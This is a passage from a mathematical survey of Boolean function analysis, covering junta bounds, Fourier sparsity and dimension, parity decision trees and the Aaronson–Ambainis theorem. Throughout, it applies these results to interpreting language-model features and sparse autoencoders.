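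This gives a hitting set of at most d · 2d² = 2d³ variables. Chiarelli and colleagues removed the factor 2 by repeatedly plugging copies of a function into itself. Each round multiplies both the degree and the size of the smallest hitting set. If that size exceeded the cube of the degree, then after enough rounds it would exceed twice the cube of the new degree, contradicting the 2d³ bound.

Wellens then lowered the constant by tracking block sensitivity as well as degree. Fixing all the variables in an interaction of order d lowers the block sensitivity by at least 1. A function that needs a large hitting set therefore has much less block sensitivity left afterward, and its degree is easier to lower the next time. Wellens also used linear programming to find tighter limits on block sensitivity for degrees up to 14, such as 58 rather than 100 at degree 10. These changes gave a bound of 4.416·2^d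 in 2019. In the final version, a better general bound on block sensitivity lowered this to 4.394·2^d, Wellens's current record.

### How close the bounds are to the truth

A function of four variables shows that the 1994 bound is exact at degree 2:

f(s, t, x, y) = ½(sx + tx + sy − ty).

If s and t are equal, the terms with y cancel and the output is sx. If they differ, the terms with x cancel and the output is sy. The output is therefore always +1 or −1. All four variables are relevant, which is the most that the bound d·2^(d−1) allows at degree 2. Each variable appears in two terms with coefficients of ±½, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, the smallest possible for a relevant variable at degree 2. The four influences add up to 2, the largest possible sum at this degree.

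Repeating the construction gives larger examples. One copy of the function replaces x, and a second copy with its own variables replaces y. Now s and t determine which copy gives the output and whether its sign is reversed. The new function has degree 3 and 2·4 + 2 = 10 relevant variables. Each further round adds 1 to the degree, doubles the number of variables and adds two more, which gives 22 variables at degree 4 and 46 at degree 5. At degree d, there are 1.5·2^d − 2 variables. Chiarelli and colleagues published this construction, and Tarannikov and colleagues had already cited a cryptographic one that has the same number of variables after the same translation.

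The table compares these examples with the two upper bounds, rounded down.

| Degree | Variables in the example, 1.5·2^d − 2 | 1994 bound, d·2^(d−1) | Current bound, 4.394·2^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| 5 | 46 | 80 | 140 |
| 8 | 382 | 1,024 | 1,124 |
| 10 | 1,534 | 5,120 | 4,499 |
| 20 | 1.57 million | 10.5 million | 4.61 million |

The 1994 bound is the smaller of the two up to degree 8, and anyone checking all the interactions in a network is unlikely to go beyond that degree. At degree 8, Wellens's calculations for individual degrees give a bound of 1,008, slightly better than either formula.

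For high degrees, the true maximum lies between 1.5 and 4.394 times 2^d. Wellens calculated that the same method can't bring the upper constant below about 3.96 without either a tighter bound on block sensitivity than the known examples suggest is possible or an improvement to another step of the argument. Monotone functions, in which turning a variable on never changes the output from 1 to 0, have at most 1.325·2^d relevant variables. The same bound holds when turning some variables on can only change the output from 1 to 0, because swapping "on" and "off" for those variables makes the function monotone. For large degrees, this is at least 11 percent fewer variables than in the example above, so some of the functions with the most variables must have a variable that changes the output from 0 to 1 in some contexts and from 1 to 0 in others when turned on.

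### Few interactions as well

Low degree also limits the sparsity of a two-valued function, because its nonzero Fourier coefficients can't be arbitrarily small. *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) includes a proof that they are all whole-number multiples of 2^(1−d). This can be seen by writing f as 2g − 1, where g has outputs 0 and 1. The weights in the AND expansion of g are sums and differences of its outputs, so they are whole numbers. Replacing each zᵢ with (1 + xᵢ)/2 gives the Fourier expansion of g. Each product has at most d variables, so it contributes multiples of 2⁻ᵈ, and doubling g turns these into multiples of 2^(1−d).

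A nonzero coefficient therefore has a square of at least 4^(1−d). By Parseval's identity the squares add up to 1, so

sparsity ≤ 4^(d−1).

The function of s, t, x and y reaches this limit with four coefficients, and the larger functions built from it reach it too. Each round of the construction halves the coefficients and quadruples their number, so the function with ten variables has 16 coefficients of ±¼. These functions have the most coefficients possible for their degree and, for large degrees, the most variables of any known example.

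The limit is much stronger than the one we get by counting possible interactions. Twelve variables have 299 subsets with at most three members, but a two-valued function of degree 3 can have only 16 interactions. At degree 4 the limit is 64, still few enough for a person to read. It is 256 at degree 5 and 262,144 at degree 10. Since junta size is at most sparsity times degree, a two-valued function of degree d depends on at most d·4^(d−1) variables. This also proves that low degree forces a small junta, but with a weaker bound of 48 variables at degree 3 instead of 12.

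The gaps between possible coefficients also make them easier to measure. Every coefficient of a two-valued function of degree 3 is a multiple of ¼, so rounding an estimate with an error below ⅛ gives the exact value. With a thousand random inputs, an estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true coefficient, and the same thousand outputs can be used for every coefficient. Such a function has no tiny nonzero coefficients whose squares could add up unnoticed, which was a serious problem in the search through 50 million pairs. However, that search concerned real-valued quantities, and rounding is valid only for an exactly two-valued function of known degree.

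### A minimum degree for functions of many variables

The theorem also works in reverse. If a two-valued function depends on n variables, then n ≤ 4.394·2^d, and taking logarithms gives

d ≥ log₂ n − 2.14.

Nisan and Szegedy stated their result in this form, but in place of the constant 2.14 they had a term that grows very slowly with n. The examples with 1.5·2^d − 2 variables show that the constant can't be smaller than about 0.58.

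A verdict that depends on 1,000 features must therefore have degree at least 8, even if the underlying score is a sum of 1,000 separate effects and has degree 1. Checking pairs and triples is then enough to fully describe the score, but not the verdict. Conversely, a verdict that involves only pairs and triples can depend on at most 12 features, so finding 13 features that each change the verdict on some input would disprove the claim that it involves only pairs and triples.

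For a dictionary of 34 million features, the current bound is informative only up to degree 22, where it limits the relevant features to no more than 18.4 million, so at least 15.6 million have no effect on the verdict. At degree 23, it allows 36.9 million, more than the dictionary contains. At degree 25, some two-valued functions depend on all 34 million. The bound stops being useful for exhaustive testing at much lower degrees, since even the function with 46 variables at degree 5 has 70 trillion input settings.

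### Variables with more than two values

Some variables in networks have more than two meaningful values, like the three-level node in the bracket circuit or the months in the conference prompts. The degree of a function of such variables is the largest number of variables in any one term, regardless of their powers. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, proved that if each variable has q ≥ 3 values, a two-valued function of degree d has at most m·q^d relevant variables, where m = 2q(q² + 4q + 1)/(q − 1)⁴. The proof adapts the one by Chiarelli and colleagues, using weights that are powers of 1/q. For q = 3, a more careful calculation gives 2.854·3^d, though an earlier bound by Valyuzhenich is smaller up to degree 7. If each variable is one of the twelve months, a yes-or-no answer of degree 2 can depend on at most 45 variables. The best general example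 has (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) relevant variables, which is 13 in this case. Potapov gives other bounds that also take the powers of the variables into account, and extends the method to three-valued outputs.

### Functions of nearly low degree

A trained network is unlikely to have exactly zero weight above a low order, so it matters whether a version of the theorem holds when that weight is merely small. *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas* (Kindler and Safra, 2004) proved that one does. Suppose f has outputs ±1, and the squares of its coefficients above order d add up to ε. If ε is below a threshold that depends only on d, there is a two-valued function g of degree d whose mean squared difference from f is only slightly more than ε. This modern statement of the result is from *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2017). Where f and g disagree,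 the squared difference is 4, so they disagree on about ε/4 of all inputs. Since g is two-valued and has degree d, it has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant variables.

Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved the case d = 1 earlier. If almost all the weight of a two-valued function is on the constant and single variables, then the function is close to a constant, a single variable or the negative of a single variable. Majority votes do not contradict this, because they have too much weight on higher orders.

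The theorem is hard to apply to a real network because the threshold is so small. If each variable is on half the time, Kindler and Safra's threshold is 3^(−8d) divided by an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, at degree 2 the weight above order 2 would have to be less than one part in 43 million. The experiment with lists of animals left 3.2 percent of the variance above order 2, in a real-valued score. Bourgain proved a related theorem that allows much more weight on high orders, roughly 1/√d. But as *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) points out, the size of the junta in Bourgain's theorem depends on how close a match one wants, whereas in Kindler and Safra's it depends only on d.

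A close approximation can still miss rare exceptions, as with the AND of twenty variables, and these exceptions can depend on any number of other features. Only the exact theorem rules them out.

Features that are rarely on cause a further problem. How close two functions are depends on how often each feature is on, although the exact theorem is unaffected because the degree and the set of relevant variables don't depend on this. Dinur and colleagues give the example of a sum z₁ + … + zₘ of 0/1 variables that are each on with a small probability. As long as two of them are hardly ever on together, the sum is almost always 0 or 1. The sum has degree 1, but it then nearly equals the OR of all m variables, which depends on every one of them.

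Sparse autoencoders have features of this kind. In PolySAE, a typical feature is on for one token in 256. If the features were independent and equally common, the sum of 25 of them would differ from their OR on only 0.4 percent of tokens. In the transcoder with 10 million features and 88 active per token, the sum of about 11,000 features would match their OR equally well. A verdict could therefore look almost perfectly additive on ordinary text and still depend on thousands of features. Dinur and colleagues proved that when features are rare, functions of nearly low degree are close to what they call sparse juntas. These can depend on many variables, but on a typical input only a limited number of terms in their AND expansion are nonzero.

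PolySAE also turns on exactly 64 features every time, so most of the 2ⁿ settings never occur, while the exact theorem assumes two-valued outputs on all of them. If exactly one feature is on, the sum of any m features is always 0 or 1, so a two-valued function of degree 1 can depend on any number of variables. But Filmus and Ihringer (2018) proved in *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* that there is a constant C such that, if at least Cᵈ features are on and at least Cᵈ are off, a two-valued function of degree d depends on at most Cᵈ features. Chiarelli and colleagues note that the maximum number of relevant variables is then no larger than for functions on all 2ⁿ settings, so the sharper bounds also apply. The example with ten variables at degree 3 shows that C is at least 2.15, so with 64 features on, Filmus and Ihringer's result covers degree 5 at most.

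## Two-valued outputs: a short list means few parities, not few variables

A two-valued function of low degree has few interactions and few relevant variables, but a function with few interactions can still have high degree and many relevant variables. For example, the parity of 1,000 variables is a single interaction of degree 1,000.

A short list does restrict a two-valued function in other ways. Its coefficients can take only certain values, and its output depends on only a few parities, although each parity may contain thousands of variables.

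### Coefficients come in steps

Gopalan, O'Donnell and colleagues proved in *Testing Fourier Dimensionality and Sparsity* (2011) that the coefficients of a two-valued function with s interactions are all whole-number multiples of a power of ½ that depends only on s. Tsang, Xie and Zhang give the sharp version in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* (2015). If s is at least 2, the coefficients are multiples of 2^(1−m), where m is log₂ s rounded down. With 100 interactions, for example, they are multiples of 1/32.

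A slightly weaker version has a short proof, which uses bins like those of SPEX. Flipping k random groups of variables in every combination gives 2ᵏ versions of an input. To isolate an interaction S, we reverse the sign of the output wherever the flips reverse x_S, and then average over all the versions. Another interaction survives the averaging only if each of the k groups affects its sign the same way it affects the sign of x_S, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. If 2ᵏ is at least s, the expected number of other survivors is below 1, so some choice of groups leaves only S. The average then equals c(S) or −c(S). Because it is an average of 2ᵏ outputs of ±1, whose sum is even, c(S) is a multiple of 2^(1−k).

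So no two-valued function has exactly two, three, five, six or seven interactions. With two or three, the coefficients would have to be whole numbers, and since their squares add up to 1, only one could be nonzero. With five to seven, they would have to be multiples of ½, so at most four could be nonzero.

As with low degree, the steps make it possible to measure coefficients exactly. For a list of 100 interactions, 100,000 random inputs give each coefficient with a typical error of about 0.003, small enough to round to the nearest 1/32. The steps are much finer when variables have more than two values. For variables with twelve values, such as months, Chakraborty, Datta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Structure of sparse Boolean functions over Abelian groups* a lower limit on the size of nonzero coefficients of only 1/(4s²) for s interactions, or 1/40,000 for 100.

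Gopalan and colleagues also considered functions that are nearly sparse. If the squared coefficients outside the s largest add up to at most 1/(400s⁴), then f agrees on all but a tiny share of inputs with a two-valued function that has at most s interactions. For s = 100, the squared coefficients outside the list can make up at most one part in 40 billion of the total. The theorem doesn't apply to the best SPEX lists, which left about 3 percent of the variance unexplained and described real-valued scores.

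### Fourier dimension

The Fourier dimension of a function is the smallest number of parities whose values determine the output. A single parity has dimension 1, however many variables it contains.

The function of four variables from the previous section makes a good example:

f(s, t, x, y) = ½(sx + tx + sy − ty).

Let u = sx, v = tx and w = sy. In the product uvw, the variables s and x appear twice and drop out, which leaves ty. Hence

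f = ½(u + v + w) − ½uvw,

which is the majority of u, v and w. Three parities determine the output, although all four variables are relevant. Two parities would not be enough, because two parities and their product give only three different interactions, and f has four.

If u, v and w are instead the parities of three disjoint sets of 1,000 variables, their majority still has four interactions and dimension 3, but it has degree 3,000 and depends on all 3,000 variables. Its truth table has eight rows in terms of u, v and w, and 2³⁰⁰⁰ in terms of the original variables.

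This kind of rewriting works for any function of dimension k. *Sub-linear Upper Bounds on Fourier dimension of Boolean Functions* (Sanyal, 2018) extends the k parities to n parities, chosen so that every setting of the old variables matches exactly one setting of the new ones. The function f is a k-junta in the new variables. The number of interactions stays the same, because a product of parities is a parity. Degree and junta size can change. In the example, the degree rises from 2 to 3 and the junta size falls from 4 to 3.

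The dimension is at least log₂ s, because k parities have only 2ᵏ possible products. It is at most s, because the interactions themselves determine the output. A real-valued function can reach this upper limit, as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ does with three interactions and dimension 3. A two-valued function with more than one interaction cannot reach it, because its square is always 1. In the expanded square, the product of any two interactions must therefore cancel against the product of another two, so some interactions are products of others. In the majority of u, v and w, for example, the product of u and v cancels against the product of w and uvw.

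Sanyal (2019), in *Fourier Sparsity and Dimension*, proved that this overlap has to be substantial. A two-valued function with s interactions has dimension at most a constant times √s log s. The bound can't be improved much, because the address function, in which some variables select which of the others gives the output, has s interactions and dimension at least √s. With 65,536 interactions, that is at least 256 parities.

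Testing for a small dimension doesn't require finding the parities. If f has dimension k, flipping a random set of variables leaves all k parities unchanged with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, and the output then stays the same for every input. If the dimension is higher than k, the share of sets that leave the output unchanged on every input is at most half of 2⁻ᵏ. Gopalan and colleagues estimate this share by trying many random sets on many random inputs. Their test rejects functions that differ from every function of dimension k on more than a share ε of inputs, and it needs a number of runs proportional to k·4ᵏ/ε. This number doesn't depend on the number of variables, so a network with 34 million features needs no more runs than one with a hundred.

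### Parity decision trees

The Fourier dimension is the number of parities one needs when choosing all of them in advance. Fewer may be enough if each choice can depend on earlier answers. In a parity decision tree, one looks up the parity of a set of variables at each step, and the answer determines the next step. The tree's depth is the largest number of lookups on any input.

A tree of depth 2 can compute the majority of u, v and w. It first looks up the product uv, which is +1 exactly when u and v agree. If they agree, the majority is u, and if they disagree, it is w, so one more lookup gives the output. In the original variables, uv is st, so the tree compares s with t and then looks up either sx or sy.

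A function with a shallow tree has a fairly short list of interactions. A tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ endpoints. Each endpoint is described by at most D parities and contributes at most 2ᴰ products of them, so s ≤ 4ᴰ.

In the other direction, Tsang, Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture*, gave a construction that leads to a tree of depth O(√s). They first proved that fixing some O(√s) parities makes the output constant. They did this by repeatedly fixing a parity so that the two largest coefficients merge with the same sign. For the output to become constant, every interaction must merge with at least one other so that they can cancel. Which interactions merge depends only on the chosen parities, not on their values, so looking up the same parities roughly halves the number of interactions whatever the answers are. The next round needs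 only about √(s/2) lookups, the one after that √(s/4), and the total is still O(√s).

Montanaro and Osborne conjectured that much shallower trees exist, with depth at most a fixed power of log s. For a trillion interactions, √s is a million, while (log₂ s)² is about 1,600. For a list of 100, which a person could read, this advantage disappears, since √s is 10 and (log₂ s)² is about 44.

This is called the log-rank conjecture for XOR functions, and the name comes from a problem about communication. Alice knows x, Bob knows y, and they want to compute f(xy), where xy multiplies matching entries. In 0/1 notation, this multiplication is the XOR operation. The parity of S for xy is x_S · y_S, so

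f(xy) = Σ c(S) · x_S · y_S.

The matrix of all values of f(xy), with a row for each x and a column for each y, is therefore a sum of s matrices of rank 1, and its rank is exactly s. Alice and Bob can follow a parity decision tree by exchanging two bits per lookup. Lovász and Saks conjectured in 1988 that for any two-valued function of x and y, the number of bits they need to exchange is at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the matrix's rank. Hatami, Hosseini and Lovett showed that if an XOR function can be computed by exchanging few bits, then f also has a shallow parity decision tree, so the two conjectures are equivalent for XOR functions.

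The conjecture was still open in November 2026. The exponent of log s would have to be at least about 1.63, because O'Donnell, Sun and others found functions whose depth grows that fast. Researchers know more about the AND expansion. If Alice and Bob combine their inputs with AND instead of XOR, the rank equals the number of AND terms. *Quantum-Classical Equivalence for AND-Functions* (2026) cites a communication bound of O((log s)⁵ · log n), where s now counts AND terms, so the corresponding conjecture holds up to a factor of log n.

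### Degree over the two-element field

The best recent progress on the XOR conjecture uses a different degree. Write the inputs and the output as 0 and 1, and express the output as a sum of products in arithmetic modulo 2. The number of variables in the largest product is the degree over the two-element field. One can find it by taking the AND expansion and dropping every term with an even weight. For variables a, b and c, the AND expansion of the majority is

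ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

The last term vanishes modulo 2, so the function has degree 2 over the two-element field but Fourier degree 3. The gap can be much larger. A parity has degree 1 over this field, so the majority of three parities has degree at most 2, even if each parity has 1,000 variables.

A low degree of this kind doesn't guarantee a short list. The inner product, z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ + … + zₙ₋₁zₙ modulo 2, has degree 2, but all 2ⁿ of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero.

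| Function with outputs ±1 | Relevant variables | Fourier degree | Degree over the two-element field | Sparsity | Fourier dimension | Depth of parity tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 1,000 variables | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three variables | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Majority of three separate parities of 1,000 variables | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AND of ten variables | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
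| Inner product of ten variables | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 10 | 6 |

Shengyu Zhang (2026), in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4ᵈ log ‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions*, proved in November 2026 that a function of degree d ≥ 2 over the two-element field has a parity decision tree of depth at most

1 + (2^(2d−1) − 5)/6 · log₂ s.

This is O(4ᵈ log s). At degree 2 it becomes 1 + ½ log₂ s, which is exact, as the table confirms for the majority and the inner product. At degree 3 the coefficient of log₂ s is 4.5, so a function with a trillion interactions has a tree of depth at most 181. The earlier bound by Tsang and colleagues had a logarithm raised to the power d − 2 and a factor of 2^(d²/2), so it proved the conjecture only for functions of constant degree. The new bound also covers degrees that grow like log log s.

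The proof lowers the degree one step at a time. An example from Tsang, Xie and Zhang shows why parities are good at this:

(z₁ + … + zₙ)(zₙ₊₁ + … + z₂ₙ)(z₂ₙ₊₁ + … + z₃ₙ), modulo 2.

Fixing the parity in the first bracket lowers the degree from 3 to 2, while doing the same by fixing single variables requires at least n of them. Zhang shows that, for a function of degree j ≥ 3, looking up at most 4^(j−2) · log₂ s parities lowers the degree, whatever their values. Lookups never increase the number of interactions, so the same value of s works at every step, and the logarithms add instead of multiplying.

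The degree over the two-element field can be as high as log₂ s, and the new bound is worse than O(√s) once the degree exceeds roughly a quarter of log₂ s. The proof also doesn't give an efficient way to find the tree.

### Reading the list

To understand a short list of interactions, a reader needs to know what each parity means. The product of two features is +1 when both are on or both are off, so it can represent something familiar, such as whether two names have the same gender. "An even number of these 1,000 features are off" has no such familiar meaning, and a shallow decision tree built from parities like this is just as hard to understand.

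A program can still use a complete list that nobody can interpret, for example to check that no interaction on the list includes a deceptive feature. But large parities make the list sensitive to features missing from the dictionary. If a dictionary misses each relevant feature with an independent probability of 1 percent, it contains both features in a pair 98 percent of the time. It contains all the features in a 1,000-variable parity only about one time in 23,000, and knowing the values of 999 of them gives no information about the parity.

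The short lists that researchers have found in language models don't settle whether this problem occurs in practice, because SPEX is designed to decode interactions of about five variables or fewer. Transformers' bias toward low sensitivity is some evidence against large parities. The average sensitivity is the sum of |S| · c(S)². If a two-valued function has 100 interactions, each c(S)² is at least 1/1,024. With an average sensitivity of 2, the orders of the interactions then add up to at most 2,048, so the function has at most 2,048 relevant variables. For 16 interactions at the same average sensitivity, the limit is 128.

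## Real-valued outputs: where the link breaks and what a bounded range restores

Most of the experiments described so far recorded a score, such as the log-odds of an answer, instead of a yes or no. A score can have low degree and still depend on every feature in the network. The strength of the link between degree and junta size depends on which values the output can take.

### Scores without a fixed range

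The link breaks completely for the normalized sum

f(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n,

an example from Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*. It has degree 1. Each of its n coefficients is 1/√n, so every influence is 1/n and the variance is 1. The best approximation that uses only k of the variables keeps their k terms and misses a share 1 − k/n of the variance. With a million variables, an explanation based on a thousand of them misses 99.9 percent.

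The plain average is a milder counterexample because its variance is 1/n, so the constant function 0 approximates it well for large n. No small set of variables gives even a rough approximation of the normalized sum.

Nisan and Szegedy's proof fails at the same step as it does for the average, which is the lower bound on each relevant variable's influence. Flipping xᵢ always changes the output, but the squared half-change is only 1/n.

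### Outputs on a grid

A lower limit returns if the changes can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose the outputs lie in [−1, 1] and any two of them differ by a whole number of steps of size δ. A half-change that isn't zero is then at least δ/2. A relevant variable still changes the output on at least a 2^(1−d) share of inputs, because that part of the proof uses only the degree. Hence

influence of xᵢ ≥ 2^(1−d) · δ²/4.

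The squared output is at most 1, so the influences still add up to at most d. Dividing gives

number of relevant variables ≤ d · 2^(d−1) · 4/δ².

For outputs of ±1, δ is 2 and this is the original bound.

With 256 evenly spaced levels, δ is 2/255 and 4/δ² is 65,025, so the bound at degree 3 rises from 12 variables to 780,300. The bound still holds for a dictionary of any size, but it allows far too many variables for anyone to try every setting of them.

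The bound is also loose, allowing 65,025 variables at degree 1 when the true maximum is 255. At that degree, each relevant variable moves the output by at least one step, these moves add up when every variable is set to raise the output, and the whole range has only 255 steps. Using absolute changes gives a better bound at higher degrees too. Filmus, Hatami, Keller and Lifshitz proved that the absolute changes from flipping each variable of an input separately add up to at most 2d². A relevant variable changes the output by at least δ on at least a 2^(1−d) share of inputs, so there are at most d²·2ᵈ/δ relevant variables. For 256 levels, this limit is 255 at degree 1 and 9,180 at degree 3, and 9,180 variables are still too many for a complete table.

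Computers store every number with finite precision, so every network's output lies on some grid. For a grid with 65,536 levels, the first bound exceeds four billion variables even at degree 1. Rounding to a coarser grid doesn't help, because it changes the degree. For example, the average of 1,000 variables has degree 1, and it still depends on all 1,000 after rounding to 256 levels. A degree-1 function with 256 levels can't depend on that many variables, so rounding must have raised the degree.

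If there are only a few possible outputs, their spacing doesn't matter. Filmus (2022), in *Junta threshold for low degree Boolean functions on the slice*, reduces this case to the two-valued one. For each possible output a, take the product, over all other possible outputs b, of

(f(x) − b)/(a − b).

Suppose f has degree d and m possible outputs. For any output a, the product of (f − b)/(a − b) over all other outputs b is 1 where f equals a and 0 everywhere else. It has m − 1 factors, so its degree is at most (m − 1)d, and the two-valued theorem applies to it. For example, suppose a model can refuse, comply or ask for clarification, and some numerical coding of these three outcomes has degree 2. Each product then has degree at most 4 and depends on at most 32 variables. Two of the products determine the outcome, so the outcome depends on at most 64 variables. With 256 possible outputs, the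 same argument gives a bound above 2²⁵⁵ even at degree 1.

Filmus considers inputs with a fixed number of features on, as in PolySAE, where 64 features are active on every token. The main result is that a two-valued function of degree d depends on a bounded number of features if at least 2d features are on and at least 2d are off. This threshold is exact, and with 64 features on it covers every degree up to 32, whereas the earlier theorem of Filmus and Ihringer covered degree 5 at most. The bound on the number of features can be enormous because the proof relies on Ramsey's theorem. For a function with m evenly spaced output values, the threshold is m·d, so 64 active features are too few for an output with 256 levels. For example, the number of active features in any chosen group has degree 1 and takes at most 65 values, but the group can be as large as the dictionary.

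### Outputs in a bounded range

If the output is only required to stay between −1 and 1, a function of low degree is close to a junta but needn't be one. Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues proved that for every such function of degree d, there is a junta on 2^O(d)/ε² variables whose mean squared difference from it is at most ε. Here 2^O(d) stands for 2 to the power of some constant times d. This bound doesn't depend on how many variables the function has.

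At degree 1 the proof takes a few lines. Set each xᵢ to match the sign of its coefficient, and then reverse them all. The two outputs differ by twice the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and they both lie in [−1, 1], so

Σ |cᵢ| ≤ 1.

Since Σ |cᵢ| ≤ 1, at most 1/ε coefficients can be larger than ε in absolute value. The squares of the others add up to at most ε · Σ |cᵢ| ≤ ε, so dropping them gives a mean squared error of at most ε. A hundred variables are therefore enough for a mean squared error of 0.01. For the normalized sum, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to √n, which is also its largest possible output.

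At higher degrees, interactions could cancel the single-variable terms where those terms add up to something large. The proof handles this by adding random noise to the input. Suppose that many variables of small influence together hold a fixed share of the variance, all of it in single-variable terms. Like the normalized sum, these terms add up to a large number on some input x. The proof flips each variable of x with probability (1 − ρ)/2 and averages the output over the flips. This multiplies every term of order r by ρʳ, so the average is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most d, and its linear coefficient is the large number. By a property of Chebyshev polynomials, such a polynomial must be large at one of d + 2 fixed values of ρ. Interactions therefore cannot cancel the sum at every noise level, and f itself must leave its range somewhere. If the variance lies in higher orders, the proof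 first fixes a random selection of variables, which turns part of that variance into single-variable terms.

The theorem also covers functions of nearly low degree, meaning that their squared coefficients above order d add up to at most exp(−O(d² log d)/ε). O'Donnell and Zhao (2015) removed the logarithm in *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications*, and for fixed ε the resulting bound is optimal up to the constant in the exponent. Bourgain's theorem for two-valued functions allows a much larger sum, roughly 1/√d.

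A majority vote with noise shows why bounded functions need a stricter condition. Let f be the expected outcome of a majority vote among n voters when each vote is flipped with probability ¼. The noise divides every coefficient of order r by 2ʳ, so the squared coefficients above order 10 add up to less than 1/4,000,000. No experiment on a language model could distinguish this function from one of degree 10. Yet the squared single-variable coefficients add up to about 0.16, spread equally over all n voters, so any function that ignores half the voters approximates f with a mean squared error of at least 0.08.

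The output must also stay in range on every input. O'Donnell and Zhao proved that a function of degree d with substantial variance and only small influences must leave [−1, 1] with probability at least exp(−O(d²)). Such outputs can be too rare for a sample to catch, so a function that stayed in range during testing may not be bounded. A probability avoids this problem because it lies between 0 and 1 by definition.

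### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The junta theorem implies that a bounded function of degree d has at least one variable of sizable influence, but the guaranteed size shrinks exponentially with d. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that it shrinks only polynomially. They were interested in quantum computers, because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after T queries to its input is a bounded function of degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, a classical algorithm can imitate the quantum one on most inputs by looking up influential variables one after another.

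O'Donnell and Zhao explain briefly where the exponential loss came from. Suppose the variables form two groups, y and z, and every interaction contains exactly one y variable. For fixed z, the function is additive in y, so by the argument for degree 1, the absolute values of its coefficients gᵢ(z) sum to at most 1. The influence of yᵢ, however, is the average of gᵢ(z)². As a polynomial of degree d − 1, gᵢ can have a root-mean-square value well above its average absolute value, and the general inequality between the two has a factor of e^(d−1).

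Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, removed the exponential loss in November 2026. Every function of degree d with outputs in [−1, 1] has a variable with

influence ≥ c · Var(f)^(5/2)/d⁶,

where c is about 0.00008. For degree 10 and variance ¼ this is 2.5 × 10⁻¹², while an earlier bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez gives 2.7 × 10⁻²³. At degree 2 the earlier bound is still the better one, and at degree 3 it usually is, because the new constant is so small.

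The proof uses fractional certificates. A fractional certificate of f at an input x gives each variable a nonnegative weight. For every other input y, the weights of the variables on which x and y differ must add up to at least |f(x) − f(y)|. The certificate's size is the sum of all its weights. For the average of n variables, giving each variable a weight of 2/n yields a certificate of size 2 at every input. When f outputs only 0 and 1, an ordinary certificate is a fractional certificate whose weights are all 0 or 1.

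The proof uses low degree only once, to show that every input has a fractional certificate of size at most π²d². Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved this with a smaller constant. The bound relies on Markov's inequality for polynomials, as does the bound on block sensitivity.

The new part is an inequality for functions g with outputs 0 and 1. Choose a fractional certificate at every input. Let A₁ be the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals 1/cost where g = 1 and zero elsewhere, and define A₀ in the same way for g = 0. Then some variable changes the output with probability at least

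4 · A₁ · A₀.

If g is 1 on half the inputs and no certificate costs more than K, this is at least 1/K².

To prove the inequality, Turturean forms a matrix with a row and a column for every input where g = 1. The entry for inputs x and z is the product of symbols sᵢ over all variables on which x and z agree. The determinant is a nonzero polynomial in these symbols because the diagonal product has a higher degree than any other product in its expansion. In a term of lowest degree, the exponent of sⱼ is at most the number of inputs where flipping xⱼ turns g from 1 to 0, which is proportional to that variable's influence. Because of the certificates, a weighted sum of the exponents must be large, so some influence must be large too. This argument covers only pairs of inputs that differ in every variable. Fixing some variables and repeating the argument on the rest covers all other pairs.

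The last part returns to real-valued outputs. For any level t, let g be 1 where f(x) > t and 0 elsewhere. An input on the other side of t has an output at least |f(x) − t| away from f(x), so dividing the weights at x by |f(x) − t| gives a fractional certificate for g. When f(x) is close to t, this certificate has a very large total weight. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain that this does no harm because the inequality averages the reciprocals of the total weights, so these inputs contribute little. A version based on the largest total weight would fail. Turturean integrates over all t, which gives a variable whose flips change f by a sizable amount on average. To get from average changes to influences, the proof averages f over the variables whose changes are mostly tiny and applies the result to the function that remains.

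An AI system found the proof. Turturean ran it at the company Physical Superintelligence, using many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model to search the literature, propose ideas and combine them. The first complete proof came on the third day of the run and gave the weaker bound Var⁸/d¹², up to a constant. The model then improved the exponents. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the theorem. Within days, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, gave a second proof, with a bound of order Var¹²/d¹². Their proof needs only a special case of Turturean's inequality for certificates, which they reprove from scratch.

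The junta size in the theorem has to grow exponentially with d. Consider an address function in which ten variables select one of 1,024 others, whose value is the output. Its degree is 11. Each selecting variable has influence ½, and each of the others has influence 1/1,024. If a function doesn't depend on half of the 1,024, its output is independent of the correct value on half the inputs, so its mean squared error is at least ½. Each additional selecting variable raises the degree by 1 and doubles the number of variables that a good approximation needs. Looking up influential variables one at a time works better because each value can determine which variable to look up next, and here eleven lookups are enough on any input.

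The theorem is also hard to use as a test on a real network. To prove with it that a degree-2 function has variance below 0.01, one would have to show that every influence is below about 10⁻¹¹. At degree 1, some influence is always at least the square of the variance, so it would be enough to show that every influence is below 10⁻⁴.

### Bounded functions have short lists

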